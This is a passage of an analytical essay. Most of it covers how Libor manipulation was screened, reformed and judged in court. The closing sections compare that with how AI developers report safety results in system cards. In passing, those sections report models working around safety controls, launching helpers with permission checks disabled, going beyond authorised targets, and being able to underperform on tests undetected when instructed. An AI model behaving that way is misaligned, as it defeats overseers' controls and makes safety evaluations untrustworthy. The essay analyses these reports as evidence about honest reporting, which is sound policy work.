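For honest banks λ should be zero, because the rules did not let a bank take its own positions into account. The data covered 20 banks' quotes from 2001 to 2012 in dollars, sterling, yen and Swiss francs, at maturities of one, three and six months. The economists found a positive λ. When a bank's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its average quote over the next month was 0.07 basis points higher.

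An effect this small is about what one would expect from the records. A bank that raised its quote by one basis point on one or two of a month's 21 business days would raise its monthly average by 0.05 to 0.1 basis points. The effect was strongest for three-month dollar Libor, which had the most contracts tied to it. The economists found evidence of lowballing only when banks were under stress.

Before 2011, the effect was stronger at the five banks that regulators later punished most severely than at banks they did not punish. This is a useful check because the regulators had relied on messages and the economists on share prices. It supports the method for a group of banks, but a share price reflects the whole bank's exposure rather than the one book a trader cares about. In January 2007, a UBS submitter complained that two of the bank's own traders wanted opposite yen quotes, and no single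 figure for the bank's exposure could have predicted both requests.

After 2010 the effect disappeared at all the banks, whether or not regulators had punished them. The economists credit the investigations, which became widely known in March 2011. The timing fits, but banks were also changing their quotes less often, which may have contributed. Gensler reported that banks left their three-month dollar quotes unchanged on 55 per cent of days in 2009, 70 per cent in 2011 and 85 per cent in 2012 up to his testimony. A quote that hardly ever moves can't follow a trader's changing positions. Banks may have left their quotes unchanged out of caution, which would be a form of deterrence, or because they had so few loans left to base a new quote on.

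Gensler's testimony also gives some idea of how often the older screens raise false alarms. In September 2012 he listed several reasons to doubt Libor as it then stood, including the unchanged quotes, Libor's lower volatility than other short-term rates, and one-year quotes that did not fully reflect the price of default insurance. By then manipulation for trading profit had apparently stopped, and King and Lewis found no significant misreporting even in 2011. Gensler did not say that banks were still cheating, and he thought the decline in lending between banks was possibly the biggest problem. But someone using these comparisons as screens would still have seen flags after the misconduct had largely ended.

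### The scorecard

In the table below, a screen "caught" misconduct if it flagged behaviour that matched the banks' records in kind and approximate timing. A flag with a good innocent explanation counts as a false alarm.

| Screen | Lowballing in the crisis | A single trader's request | Coordination between banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of default insurance | Caught: right direction, unreliable sizes | Missed: one or two basis points is too small to see | Missed: can't separate an agreement from a shared fear of bad press |
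| Eurodollar rates | Caught, but probably overstated in calmer months | Missed: too noisy | Probable false alarm: investors' lawyers took a gap between two markets as proof of collusion |
| Bids at the Fed and inferred loans | Caught after Bear Stearns and Lehman failed; missed Barclays in late 2007 | Missed: too noisy | Missed: same reason as for insurance prices |
| Libor against the federal funds rate | Missed: typical error of about 28 basis points | Missed: same reason | Missed: same reason |
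| Closeness of the quotes | Caught after August 2007, if set against insurance prices | Missed: one bank's shift makes quotes less close | Probable false alarm in 2006–07: steady Fed policy explains most of it |
| Second digits | Missed in early 2008, when Libor was passing through many digits | Missed: a small shift rarely changes the digit | False alarm in 2006–07: the Fed's own target fails the test |
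| Bunching at the pivotal quote | Missed: a bank worried about its image need not stop there | Partly caught: a pattern across the panel, with many false alarms for single banks | Missed: banks acting alone also bunch |
| Bonaldi's model | Caught for the panel in late 2008; missed Barclays | Missed: assumes steady incentives for months | Missed: similar motives look like an agreement |
| Share prices | Caught only under stress | Partly caught: an average effect, never a particular request | Missed: similar exposures look like an agreement |

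Lowballing was the only kind of misconduct that the screens caught well. The best screens compared quotes with something the submitters did not control, but even those measured each bank's lowballing poorly. The Journal's average gap for Barclays was about 30 basis points, close to the 24 that its submitter admitted to on 16 April 2008. The Journal's figure for UBS was 42, but a week before the Barclays admission, UBS was quoting only 10 basis points below what it paid on commercial paper. The 10 is inexact too, because commercial paper is not a loan from another bank, but the difference between 10 and 42 is large.

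The bids and inferred loans did not reveal Barclays' shading in November and December 2007, though this may not have been a failure. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery were looking for an error in the panel's quotes as a whole, and one bank's false quote could easily go unnoticed among the other fifteen.

The bunching test was based on the right theory about traders' motives, but submitters often moved their quotes for traders by less than the theory assumes. A submitter who moves a quote by half a basis point may stop well short of the pivotal quote. On 18 December 2006, for example, four banks still quoted lower rates than Barclays, so its quote was among the eight that counted.

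None of the screens caught coordination, partly because their builders mostly studied dollar Libor. Barclays' traders made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, and 56 were about Euribor. UBS's requests to other banks and brokers were about yen Libor. The near-identical dollar quotes of 2006 and 2007 therefore suggested coordination on dollar Libor, which hardly appears in the published records.

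The evidence used to score the screens has gaps that affect the whole table. Regulators could count only requests that left a record, but traders also made requests in person. The regulators issued their notices as part of settlements and did not test every quote. Courts later took up the legal question of whether a quote that a submitter could defend became false because it also suited a trader.

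The records can show that a screen missed misconduct, but they can't give its rate of false alarms, because regulators did not prove that the banks they didn't penalise were honest. WestLB had the second-widest gap on the Journal's list but is not among the nine banks that had paid penalties by 2017. Its gap could be a false alarm or a sign of an offence that nobody pursued. The size of a penalty doesn't help much in scoring a screen either. Citigroup, first on the Journal's list, paid $0.1 billion, while Deutsche Bank, with one of the narrowest gaps, paid $3.5 billion, much of it for conduct that the Journal's comparison could not have detected.

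### Would a routine screen have exposed the scandal?

In *Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (November 2012), Abrantes-Metz and Sokol argued that if a panel bank or an antitrust authority had run a screen, it would likely have noticed anomalies in the Libor quotes, investigated further and discovered the wrongdoing. Their evidence was the steady, near-identical quotes of 2006 and 2007, which Abrantes-Metz and Metz had already examined.

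The best case for the screens is that a flag can be useful even if it is wrong about the cause. It only has to give someone a reason to open the records, and in 2006 the records were full of trader requests. An investigator who had gone to Barclays looking for a cartel in dollar Libor would have found a different offence. Something similar happened in 2008, when comparisons that pointed to lowballing led the authorities to the traders. A panel bank could have run a much better test than any outsider, because it knew what it was paying for loans, but Barclays did not start spot-checking its quotes against its own transactions until May 2010.

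In 2006, a screen's flag alone would not have justified demanding millions of pages of a bank's messages. The bank could have explained these anomalies by pointing to the Fed's unchanged target, and that answer would have been largely true. By 2008, authorities had more reason to demand the messages, because the gaps were larger and harder to explain, and newspapers were writing about them.

People who received flags also tended not to act on them. A former member of the Thomson Reuters team that compiled Libor said the team told the bankers' association about implausible quotes every week in 2008, according to Professional Adviser's *BBA 'warned about LIBOR manipulation'*. The association confirmed that it had received reports of rates "outside normal tolerances", but said they did not imply wrongdoing. So some routine check was already running, and its results went to the banks' own trade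 body.

The CFTC's investigation of Libor did not quickly stop the misconduct either. Barclays' managers ordered lower quotes in the autumn of 2008, when the enquiry was already under way, and UBS's trader ran his staggered campaign in yen more than a year after it began.

The claim therefore holds for the crisis, when a comparison with outside prices did lead to the discovery, though the first settlement took four years. It is doubtful for 2005 to mid-2007, when the flags had a good innocent explanation.

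Turner instead suggested in the FSA's audit that whistleblowing procedures, accountable senior managers and stricter duties to report suspicious activity might work better against trader manipulation than closer supervision. Barclays' history only partly supports him. On 4 December 2007 one of its submitters told a manager in writing that the panel, including Barclays, risked being seen to contribute "patently false rates". The complaint reached senior management and the compliance department within days. Compliance never spoke to the submitter, assured the FSA that Barclays' quotes were within a reasonable range, and recommended leaving things as they were.

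## What counted as a false quote: reform and the courts, 2012–2026

By 2012 regulators had the banks' messages, but they couldn't say what most of the quotes should have been. Reformers could avoid this problem by changing what banks had to report, but the courts had to decide whether quotes made under the old rules were false, usually with no true value to compare them with.

### Rules that are easier to enforce

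The Wheatley Review of September 2012 proposed keeping Libor as a survey of banks but relying less on their opinions. It recommended that banks base their quotes on actual transactions where possible, name the staff responsible for them, and record how they reached each figure. It also recommended scrapping the rates for currencies and loan lengths in which banks hardly traded, and Libor's administrators did so.

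A 2013 code of conduct required banks to stop traders from contacting submitters to influence a quote, as the Second Circuit's *United States v. Connolly* (2022) notes. A breach of this rule is much easier to prove than a false quote, because a trader's message asking for a low rate is itself a breach, whatever the bank's true borrowing cost was and whether or not the submitter complied.

The Financial Services Act 2012 also made it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. Prosecutors don't have to prove a conspiracy, and recklessness could cover a submitter who didn't care whether the figure was right. But they still have to prove that the statement was false or misleading.

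### Publishing quotes three months late

Another reform delayed the publication of each bank's quotes by three months. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) leaves lowballing out of its analysis on the grounds that this delay weakened the motive for it. A bank that has to pay more for a loan no longer reveals this to the market the same day. The delay offers less protection in a long crisis, because the bank may still be in trouble when its quotes are published.

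The delay also keeps the quotes from outsiders who might check them. Had it applied then, the Wall Street Journal's 29 May 2008 comparison of individual banks' quotes would have stopped at the end of February and missed the weeks after Bear Stearns failed. The delay also helps a trader shade a quote without anyone noticing. The broker who warned UBS's trader that a sudden drop would look "fishy" was thinking of people who would see it that day.

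Late publication makes it harder for a trader to guess where the pivotal quote will be, because banks can't see each other's recent quotes. But that uncertainty would also weaken Youle's bunching test, even after the quotes are released. The delay therefore leaves most of the screening to the administrator and the regulator, who can see the quotes immediately.

### Using the median

Youle proposed replacing the trimmed mean with the median. Coulter and colleagues say that Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam also argued for the median in 2014. With 16 quotes, the median is the average of the eighth- and ninth-ranked quotes.

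An episode at Deutsche Bank in November 2005 shows the advantage of using the median. Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders in New York, asked for a higher one-month quote because his traders were due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to quote 4.29 per cent but quoted 4.295. The other seven quotes that counted were all 4.29, so Libor was 4.29063. On $15 billion for one month, the difference is worth about $7,800. If Libor had been the median, it would have stayed at 4.29 and the false quote would have earned nothing.

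The table compares the two averages in that case and in the invented panel of 16 quotes from 5.26 to 5.41 per cent:

| Change in the quotes | Change in the trimmed mean (basis points) | Change in the median (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank quotes 4.295 instead of 4.29 | +0.0625 | none |
| Banks at 5.31 and 5.32 both quote 5.29 | −0.625 | none |
| Bank at 5.36 quotes 5.32 | −0.5 | −1 |
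| Bank at 5.36 quotes 5.29 | −0.875 | −1 |
| All 16 banks quote 20 basis points too low | −20 | −20 |

A bank already below the middle has no reason to quote lower still, because that can't lower the median. A bank above the middle can lower it, but only by as much as the gaps between the central quotes allow. In the invented panel those gaps are a full basis point, and the median moves further than the trimmed mean. In practice the central quotes were often much closer together, as in November 2005, so one bank could do very little to move the median.

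The median also tolerates more false quotes. It stays within the range of the honest quotes when up to seven banks quote absurdly low rates, while the trimmed mean does so for up to four. In Youle's simulation of late 2009, the median removed the distortion from trading motives, but it does not correct lowballing by the whole panel, as the last row shows.

### Making banks stand behind a rate

Coulter and colleagues proposed a more radical change, which was to calculate Libor from actual loans. That alone would not prevent manipulation, because a bank can deliberately overpay for a loan. Suppose the benchmark is the average rate on 100 equal loans, and a bank pays 1 basis point too much on $100 million for three months. That costs it $2,500. The average rises by only a hundredth of a basis point, but that is worth $20,000 on $80 billion of three-month contracts.

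The proposal would fine banks whose loans look manipulated, which requires a standard of comparison that the banks can't manipulate. After calculating Libor, the administrator asks each bank what rate it would charge to lend to each of the others, then draws a threshold rate at random. If a bank's stated rate is below the threshold, it may have to make the loan. The administrator uses the stated rates, sometimes together with the actual loans, to decide which transactions look manipulated.

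The random draw gives banks a reason to answer truthfully. Suppose a bank would just break even by lending to Barclays at 5.36 per cent. Any loan it has to make is at the rate drawn, as is usual in schemes of this kind. If it says 5.30 and the draw is 5.33, it may have to lend at a loss of 3 basis points. If it says 5.40 and the draw is 5.38, it misses a loan that would have earned 2 basis points. Its best answer is therefore 5.36. The stated rates don't enter Libor, so misstating them can't move the benchmark. Barclays need not receive any money, because the bank can lend to the administrator, who repays it only if Barclays would have repaid a similar loan.

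Under this scheme, other banks provide the evidence about Barclays' borrowing cost, and each may have to lend at the rate it names. The scheme can also produce a figure when there is no lending. Even in 2012, some days had no one-month or six-month dollar transactions, and Coulter and colleagues suggest using the stated rates as the benchmark when loans are that scarce.

The scheme relies on banks knowing one another's borrowing costs. Coulter and colleagues assume that every bank knows the market rate for every loan, but accept that real banks probably know the rates for only some loans. They also found that banks could still collude.

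### Replacing Libor

Regulators eventually abandoned Libor. Its last rates ended in 2024, though Euribor continues, as LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025) notes. The main dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is the median rate, weighted by loan size, on overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Enough of these loans are made every day that nobody has to estimate the rate.

But SOFR measures the cost of borrowing against government bonds. A lender holding those bonds as security has little reason to charge a weak bank more than a strong one, so SOFR barely reflects what banks pay to borrow without collateral, which Libor was meant to measure. The reform made the benchmark much harder to manipulate by no longer relying on banks' estimates of that unsecured rate, which outsiders couldn't check.

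### The American test: could the bank have borrowed at that rate?

In 2018 a New York jury convicted Connolly and Gavin Black, a Deutsche Bank derivatives trader in London, of fraud over dollar Libor. In January 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the convictions and ordered acquittals. Prosecutors had plenty of evidence that the two men had asked for helpful quotes, and three former colleagues testified that they had known it was wrong. But no witness said that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it quoted. The instructions asked at what rate a bank "could" borrow, so the court held that any rate the bank could have obtained was a true answer, whatever the motive for choosing it.

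The prosecution had argued that there was only one true rate each day. It said that the submitters' spreadsheet, called the pricer, produced that rate, and that a trader's request moved the quote away from it. Youle, the government's expert witness, testified that banks were understood to submit their one best estimate. The judges found no such requirement in the instructions.

The submitters' testimony also undermined the theory. They adjusted the pricer by hand, and one consulted five brokers a day. He sometimes followed the pricer, sometimes the brokers and sometimes a figure in between, even when no trader had made a request. At times he needed to borrow $20 billion to $25 billion a day. Larger loans often cost more, but the British Bankers' Association had deliberately left "reasonable market size" undefined.

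The court's treatment of two quotes from August 2007 shows how demanding its test was. On Sunday 12 August, Connolly asked for one-month quotes as low as possible for the next few days. On Monday, Deutsche Bank quoted 5.55 per cent, 5 basis points below any other bank, but it had quoted the same rate on the previous business day, when there was no evidence of a request.

The second quote, from 15 August, is harder to explain. A submitter told Connolly that the rate was looking like 5.57 per cent, and the bank then quoted 5.53. The judges pointed out that all 16 banks had lowered their quotes since Monday and that nobody had shown that Deutsche Bank couldn't borrow at 5.53. The message is still good evidence that the submitter departed from his own estimate to please a trader, but the court's test was whether the bank could have borrowed at the rate it quoted.

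The judges decided only that the prosecution had failed to prove, as the fraud law required, that the quotes were false or misleading. They did not decide whether the two traders had intended to defraud anyone, and they said the traders' conduct might have violated "any reasonable notion of fairness".

### The English test: did the submitter believe the figure?

On 23 July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives at UBS and Citigroup, and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over Euribor. In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the justices applied a different test from the American judges. Under English law a quote expresses the submitter's opinion of the borrowing rate, so it is false if the submitter doesn't hold that opinion, even if the bank could have borrowed at that rate.

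The justices thought the American test almost impossible for a prosecutor to meet. Taken literally, it would mean that no quote could be too high, because a bank can always borrow if it agrees to pay more than the market rate. The American judges had tried to avoid this by distinguishing rates that a bank would actually seek and accept from rates inflated to its obvious detriment. Low quotes are a more serious problem, because if nobody was lending for that period on that morning, it is very hard to prove that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rate it quoted.

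A Barclays submitter offered a trader 4.90 per cent while admitting that the quote should be 4.91. His message would be strong evidence in an English court that 4.90 was not his real opinion, but it would prove little under the American test, because Barclays might well have been able to borrow at 4.90.

The English test should therefore be easier for prosecutors, but the judge at Hayes' trial had not let the jury apply it properly. Hayes admitted asking for quotes that suited his trades. He argued that the bank could often have borrowed at any of several rates, and that he asked only for a figure at the high or low end of that range. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a quote could not be genuine if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if the submitter would have quoted the same figure anyway. Because Hayes admitted the requests, the jury had little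 to decide except whether he had been dishonest.

The UK Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided, as a question of fact, whether a quote was a genuine opinion. A jury might infer from a trader's influence that the submitter didn't believe the figure, but the judge couldn't instruct them to. The directions at Palombo's trial were less open to criticism but contained the same basic error, along with others, and the court found his conviction unsafe too.

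The court also rejected an argument, first made by the Court of Appeal in 2024, that the only right quote was the lowest rate at which the bank could borrow. Submitters usually had no actual offers to choose from. An honest submitter might know only that the bank would have had to pay something between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent, and would have no reason to assume the lowest rate. If the bank did have offers across that range, it would take the one at 2.50 and should quote that rate.

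The Supreme Court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either Hayes or Palombo, so its ruling was not a finding that they were innocent. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, agreed with the lower courts that Libor's definition did not permit a bank to take its own commercial advantage into account. The American judges had read the same instructions and found nothing in them that prohibited this.

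### The convictions quashed in October 2026

The Supreme Court's decision soon affected other cases because judges in later trials had given juries similar directions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC, 2026), which refers possible miscarriages of justice to the appeal courts, found nothing to distinguish the cases of five former Barclays employees from those of Hayes and Palombo. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of all five on 7 October 2026. Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew and Alex Pabon had been convicted over dollar Libor, and Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham over Euribor. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted them, did not oppose the appeals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). The office had also decided not to seek retrials of Hayes and Palombo.

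Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty to rigging Euribor. Bittar argued that he had entered his plea on the wrong legal basis. Because no jury decided his case, faulty jury directions can't directly explain the decision. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that the judges said they would give their reasons later.

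The Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over Libor and Euribor. Juries convicted seven and acquitted 11, and two pleaded guilty. By 9 October 2026 the courts had quashed all seven jury convictions and one of the two that followed a guilty plea.

These decisions concern the criminal guilt of individuals, so they are little help in estimating how often quotes were false. They don't undo the banks' settlements or change the content of the messages, but they do weaken the common use of those records as proof of false quotes. A message asking for a low quote shows that a trader tried to influence the bank, but it does not by itself show that the quote was false.

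### When several answers are defensible

Suppose a submitter honestly believes that the bank could borrow at anything from 5.30 to 5.33 per cent. He quotes 5.30 when the traders want a low rate and 5.33 when they want a high one. Each quote is easy to defend on its own, but over 50 requests the pattern shows the traders' influence, because a submitter who ignored them would match their wishes only about half the time if the requests were unrelated to market movements. Even a perfect match would show only that influence. He could still truthfully say that he thought each figure was as likely to be right as any other in the range.

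Small shifts are therefore hard both to detect and to prove false. Deutsche Bank's submitters typically moved a quote by half a basis point for a trader, and one testified that they kept the change small so that it wouldn't be obvious. A change too small for the screens to detect may also leave the quote at a rate the bank could have borrowed at.

A more precise question would have narrowed the submitter's choice. If the rules had required him to write down his range before speaking to any trader and then quote the midpoint, he would have had to quote 5.315, and quoting 5.30 would have clearly broken them. The same problem arises whenever someone reporting a measurement can choose among several reasonable methods, as when an AI developer decides how hard to push a model in a safety test.

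## What AI developers report about safety, and what they could gain by shading it

AI developers report most of their safety results in system cards, documents they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later.

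### What the cards contain

Dangerous-ability tests measure how much a model could help someone do serious harm. In two of Anthropic's tests, the model works through a long virology task from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score whatever it knows, so Anthropic took several such results from an earlier version without the usual safety training.

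Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and found that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses, the model worked around a safety control or started helper programs with their permission checks turned off.

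Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections resist attacks. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

The cards also give the developer's judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's own safety framework. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons, if it can substitute for the rare specialists whose scarcity now limits such weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not, but the evidence was mixed. In one exercise, five biologists, some specialists and some generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists'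 plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, but gave more weight to other findings, such as the model's lack of new ideas and its mistakes that only an expert would catch. That is reasonable, but someone else could have given the exercise more weight.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, agreed with Anthropic's CB-2 decision on the next model, Mythos 5.2. But he complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that nobody outside the company knew how high a score would have changed the decision.

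Developers also decide which results to discount. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the people being influenced were simulated. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could have given the same reasons. But Anthropic also doubted a DNA-design test on which the model did badly, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, so its scepticism was not limited to unwelcome results.

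### Who receives the results, and what the law says about false ones

System cards are public, and developers must also report some results to governments. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy rules that include California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not prescribe particular tests or how hard developers must try to draw out a model's capabilities.

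SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Half a basis point was worth $1 million to Barclays' traders on one day in March 2006. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. To qualify, a developer needs an honest belief, which was the English test for a Libor quote, and also reasonable grounds for it.

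A developer may still be hard to punish for reporting a low score from a half-hearted test. For example, it could give its model one attempt at each of 100 hacking exercises, truthfully report that the model solved 10, and describe the method accurately. The state would have to show that the developer's conclusion about the risk was misleading, and the open description of the method would help the developer's defence.

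New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties and also prohibits materially misleading statements. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine, because an auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own framework will not discover that the framework allowed weak tests.

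The European code is voluntary, but it gives the most detail on how developers should test. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also commit to eliciting a model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

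Britain had no comparable law for Libor until after the Barclays settlement.

### What a developer gains from a lower or higher score

Developers have a reason to make their models look safe, much as banks had a reason to look sound. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most "intelligent and aligned". The page cites a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. As with lowballing, the motive always favours safer-looking results, and it lasts as long as customers and regulators are watching.

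It also discourages a developer from testing harder than its rivals. If two equally capable models go through the same exercises, the company that allows more attempts will report the more alarming result. UBS gave up its more accurate dollar quotes in June 2008 for much the same reason.

The gain from staying below a threshold is more like a trader's payout, because it depends on where a particular number falls. Crossing a threshold can disrupt a developer's business. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach that level, it encrypted copies of the model, restricted who could use it at first, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

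Youle's model of a shading bank is easy to adapt. Let s be the honest score, T the threshold, B the benefit of staying at or below it, and δ the penalty for straying from the truth. A developer whose honest score is above the threshold will shade it only if:

B > (δ ÷ 2) × (s − T)²

A developer that shades a score to meet a threshold will report the threshold itself, because going lower adds to the penalty and gains nothing. To bring its virology scores down to 0.80, Anthropic would have had to take 0.01 off one and 0.07 off the other. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so the larger change would carry 49 times the penalty. Developers are therefore most tempted to shade scores just above a threshold. A Libor trader, by contrast, could profit from any change to a submission that moved the average, however small.

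Anthropic reported that both scores were above the line. This is weak evidence of its honesty, because it had little to gain by hiding them. It already treated its earlier models as if they had crossed the relevant threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and it had the matching safeguards in place. The thresholds that would have brought new burdens depended on judgement, so a developer could stay below them without changing any score.

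Developers also want to show how capable their models are, which gives them a reason not to understate dangerous abilities. OpenAI's launch page advertises a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Anthropic reports results on the same test among its measures of dangerous cyber abilities. A company that held its model back on ExploitBench to make it look safer would have a lower score to advertise.

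Banks could also have opposing motives, but AI developers' motive to seek high scores is much stronger for some abilities than for others. Coding, security work and research all sell, so a developer has good reason to bring out a model's full ability in tests of hacking or AI research. Few customers will pay for help with a pathogen, so the temptation to run weak tests should be greatest for biological and chemical weapons, although general skill in biology does have a market.

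Companies have reported crossing some thresholds. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and below High for AI self-improvement. In September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement as well, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings had real downsides for OpenAI, so they are evidence that developers don't always shade their results to stay under a threshold. They are weaker evidence than a bank's admission of high borrowing costs would have been, because a dangerous ability can also impress customers.

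### How the data compare with Libor's

| Feature | Three-month dollar Libor | AI safety metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 16 banks | A handful of large developers |
| Frequency | Every business day | With each release |
| Question | The same for every bank | Each developer chooses its tests and often changes them |
| Aggregation | Trimmed mean | None |
| Outside prices | Default insurance, Eurodollar rates, bids at the Fed | No market price, but outsiders can test the same model |
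| True value | What the bank would have paid, often a range | Depends on who uses the model and how hard they try |
| Measuring again later | Impossible, because that morning's market has gone | Possible while the model is still available |

AI developers publish safety results far less often than banks submitted Libor quotes. Anthropic published six cards between its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and its card for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Over the same number of business days, the Libor panel would have submitted about 1,700 three-month dollar quotes. In the more reliable of Youle's simulations, his bunching test missed most manipulating banks even with 150 days of quotes. At its current pace, Anthropic would take more than ten years to publish 150 cards.

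The many results in each card help less than one might expect, because they describe one model and often come from the same testers using the same methods. If those testers don't draw out the model's full abilities, dozens of scores may be too low at once.

The tests also keep changing. Anthropic updated its virology question set, the Virology Capabilities Test, so that newer models could use their full reasoning settings. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores and did not consider the differences meaningful. A reader with only the old score for one model and the new score for the other could easily have mistaken the gap for a real difference in ability.

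Developers drop some tests because models have become too good at them. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Anthropic stopped running several automated tests of AI research skill after recent models beat the best human scores. Dropping a test on which every model scores nearly 100 per cent is sensible, but it ends the series of scores that a screen would need. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in its older cards directly with those in its latest ones.

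Honest mistakes add noise to reported results. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had set up the original runs incorrectly. The model can also change during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its outer filters turned off, rarely refused requests in one biology test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. Unlike a bank, which could not lower its borrowing cost between the question and the answer, a developer can fix a model before release, so a good final score may show that the testing worked.

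### Whether a true value exists

Anthropic's RNA test shows how much a result depends on the conditions. A model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured properties, predicts the properties of others, and designs new sequences. In the standard version, Mythos 5.1 had two hours with computing tools and up to a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. In another version, Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier model, and it did better on every measure. Both sets of scores are correct, and a third set of conditions might have produced higher ones.

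*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates misuse by people from other dangers. For misuse, testers have a definite target, the most that a capable attacker could get from the model. They can give themselves advantages the attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. If the model still fails at the harmful task, that is fairly good evidence that the attacker would fail too. That target depends on a hypothetical attack, but it is about as well defined as a bank's borrowing cost under Libor, which depended on a hypothetical loan.

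When the danger is that a model causes harm on its own, testers need to find the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody yet knows how to show that a test has reached that limit. The model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to, though that does not show it would do so unprompted. Libor had no equivalent problem, since a borrowing cost cannot react to being measured.

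### How far the analogy holds

Like a Libor bank, an AI developer reports on itself and can shade a result through judgement, without inventing data. The comparison holds even without an equivalent of the published Libor rate. Barclays' false quote of 29 November 2007 left Libor unchanged but still misled anyone who used the quote to judge Barclays, and readers likewise use system cards to judge individual companies.

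The main argument against applying Libor's screens to AI reports is that some screens relied on Libor's structure, which AI reports lack. AI results don't feed into a shared average, so manipulated results have no fourth-lowest place to cluster around. They could cluster around a threshold instead, but only if it is a fixed number, and the most important thresholds depend on several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Even if a revision is well justified, being able to change the threshold gives a company less reason to manipulate its score.

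Coordination is also less of a worry with AI developers. A bank could move Libor further with other banks' help, which is why UBS's traders contacted them. AI developers have no common figure to move. They may still all test too lightly because each is watching the others, just as banks watched each other and kept their quotes close together.

Both arguments are right, but about different screens. The incentives are similar enough to justify checking developers' results, but tests that relied on a large panel answering the same question every day will mostly not work. AI has the advantage in the table's last row, because an outsider who doubts a developer's score can often run the test again on the same model, while nobody can go back and ask what Barclays would have paid for a loan on 13 March 2006. However, the publicly released version has safeguards that may hide the ability being tested,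 and developers eventually withdraw old models.

### Proposals for fuller reporting

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers give governments details of models still in training, which are too commercially sensitive to share widely. Test results, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that contributed information of their own. Experts who saw reports from several companies could notice if one had tested much less thoroughly than the rest, which is hard when each company publishes in its own format.

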